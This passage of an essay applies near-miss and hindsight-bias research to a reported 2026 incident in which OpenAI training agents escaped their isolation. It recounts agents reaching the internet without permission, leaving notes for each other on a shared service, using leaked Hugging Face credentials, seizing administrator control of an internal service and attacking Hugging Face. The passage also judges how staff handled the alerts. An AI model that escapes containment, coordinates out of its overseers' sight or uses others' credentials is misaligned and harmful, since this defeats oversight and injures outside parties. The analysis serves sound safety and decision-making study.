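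A run of near misses can also justify a lower estimate of risk, as it eventually did in the calculation with two safeguards. This holds only if each attempt actually tested the last safeguard and future attempts will be no harder to stop.

Reassurance is a mistake when it comes from counting the same evidence twice. If three of the last ten storms caused damage, the risk is about 30%, and that figure already includes the seven harmless storms. Someone who hears a vivid account of those seven and counts them again will get 3 in 17, or about 18%. *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) traces risky decisions after near misses to a related error, neglecting the overall rate. Concrete, detailed thinking makes the error worse by giving more weight to the particular case.

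This helps determine how much of Dillon and Tinsley's effect is irrational. If their participants' data on failures already accounted for the near misses, the extra paragraph should have made no difference. If the near misses were new evidence, some reassurance was justified, though perhaps not as much as people felt. The 2011 hurricane study calls the lower perceived risk inappropriate, which seems right for a storm that missed by luck.

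### Judging OpenAI's staff without knowing about July

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once we know it. In their review of the research, Roese and Vohs (2012) highlight its legal consequences, particularly in negligence cases, where a jury that knows about an injury has to decide whether someone should have foreseen it. Anyone who now reads about OpenAI's spring and summer is in much the same position.

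The earliest events were small. On 8 May, an agent in training received a task that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible by requiring files the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried to get onto the internet and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note asking for a missing file, and by 13 May other agents had begun to find such notes. The agents could exchange notes without a security flaw because OpenAI had given them shared access to the service where they left them.

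That month agents also used other people's leaked credentials on Hugging Face, once to search for a file and later to create a repository. OpenAI has no evidence that the later episode was connected to the July attack. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet in a way OpenAI had not allowed, helped by information on their message board.

The staff knew only part of this. Around 26 May, one team saw forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI doesn't report that anyone noticed the borrowed credentials at the time. There is also no independent account of May. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) points out that the three outside investigators had six days and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July.

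The team saw enough to justify an investigation on either account of risk. A modal theorist would have noted that agents with a working internet connection needed only a motive to attack an outside company. On the probabilistic account, forbidden internet access is far more likely if the isolation is weak than if it is sound, so even one confirmed case is strong evidence that the isolation is weak. Neither account would have led the team to expect hundreds of agents to organise an attack, which nobody had yet seen.

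The agents that built the new message board in July had trained while the old board and the unintended internet access existed. Leaving the problem in place may therefore have given the next agents a chance to learn from it, as well as delaying a repair. That effect would have been hard to see in May.

### The alert of 27 June

A month passed without known harm to outsiders. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that organisations often come to treat AI failures as normal before recognising them as hazards, and that people's reliance on a system can grow faster than the evidence warrants. Their paper offers a framework and doesn't measure how often this happens. Still, a message board is easier to tolerate once it has been around for weeks.

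The 27 June alert went off because agents were probing OpenAI's research network. The responders found that the agents were using a shared service both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but still advised letting the run continue. They apparently did not know that agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before. OpenAI's responders discovered this only in July.

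OpenAI doesn't explain the advice. One possible reason is that the alert seemed to have an innocent explanation, since agents in a hacking exercise are supposed to probe things. On the normic account, the probing alone might have passed as normal. Its likelihood ratio as evidence about the isolation was near 1, because agents would probe whether or not the isolation was sound. But the exercise didn't explain why agents that were supposed to work separately had a message board.

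A modal theorist would have judged the danger by what else had to go wrong for harm to occur. The agents could already coordinate and move around the network, and they mainly lacked a way out of it and a target. Stopping the run was sensible because they were that close to causing harm.

Someone using probabilities could have given the same advice while believing an attack was unlikely. Suppose one in 200 such alerts precedes a $50 million break-in, which a $100,000 pause would prevent. Staff who never pause will be right 199 times out of 200, so their record will look excellent. But each pause would prevent an average loss of $250,000, two and a half times its cost, so they should pause every time. The case for pausing doesn't depend on knowing in hindsight that this alert was the one in 200.

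### Found on 5 July, restarted on 7 July

When the shared service crashed on 4 July, another alert followed, and the next day responders found that agents had taken it over. There were two accurate ways to describe what had happened:

- OpenAI detected a serious compromise, took the service offline the same day, repaired the flaws it had found, and reported the main one to the software's developer on 6 July.
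- Agents had controlled an important internal service for more than a week, and OpenAI discovered this only after they had overloaded it.

The first description makes OpenAI look resilient and the second makes it look vulnerable, as in Tinsley and colleagues' experiments. Testing resumed on 7 July, which fits the first description. The quick repair was good evidence that OpenAI could fix a known flaw, but the next danger was a flaw it didn't know about.

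Staff could have made a rough estimate of that danger. In the 60 days since the attempt of 8 May, agents had found at least two serious ways round their restrictions, one in May and one in late June. If they kept finding one every 30 days on average, the chance of another within two weeks was about 37%. Someone who knew only about the June one would have estimated about 21%. OpenAI's repairs should have lowered both figures, though nobody had measured by how much, and more capable agents would raise them. Both estimates are uncertain because they rest on only one or two events, but they are uncomfortably high for a break-in.

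The difference between 21% and 37% is the value of combining two teams' knowledge. One team at OpenAI had seen the forbidden internet access in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incidents didn't know that the message board existed. The relevant people don't seem to have shared their experiences in time. In an article for PreventionWeb, a website about disaster risk, Dillon suggests studying groups whose members have experienced different kinds of near miss, to find out which experience has the most influence when they share them.

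The modal account was less useful on 7 July than on 27 June. The modal risk of another escape depended on whether the service had a second unknown flaw, and nobody could judge that without already knowing the answer. The service did have one, so the risk was high, but this is clear only in hindsight.

Agents were on the internet again by 8 July, and OpenAI's staff didn't notice their subsequent attack on Hugging Face. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's own data. This looks absurd now, and even at the time the staff should have suspected their own agents, because Hugging Face had blamed an autonomous AI system and OpenAI had found its agents in control of an internal service 12 days earlier. However, the staff had no direct evidence linking the intrusion to their agents, and other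 organisations also ran capable ones.

Investigators could test how much of such criticism is hindsight by giving the file from 27 June to experienced security staff elsewhere who don't know the case, mixed in with files on alerts that came to nothing, and asking which runs they would stop. If most of them would stop this one, OpenAI's responders made a poor decision by the standards of their profession. If most would let it continue, those standards need to change, and replacing the people on call would achieve very little.
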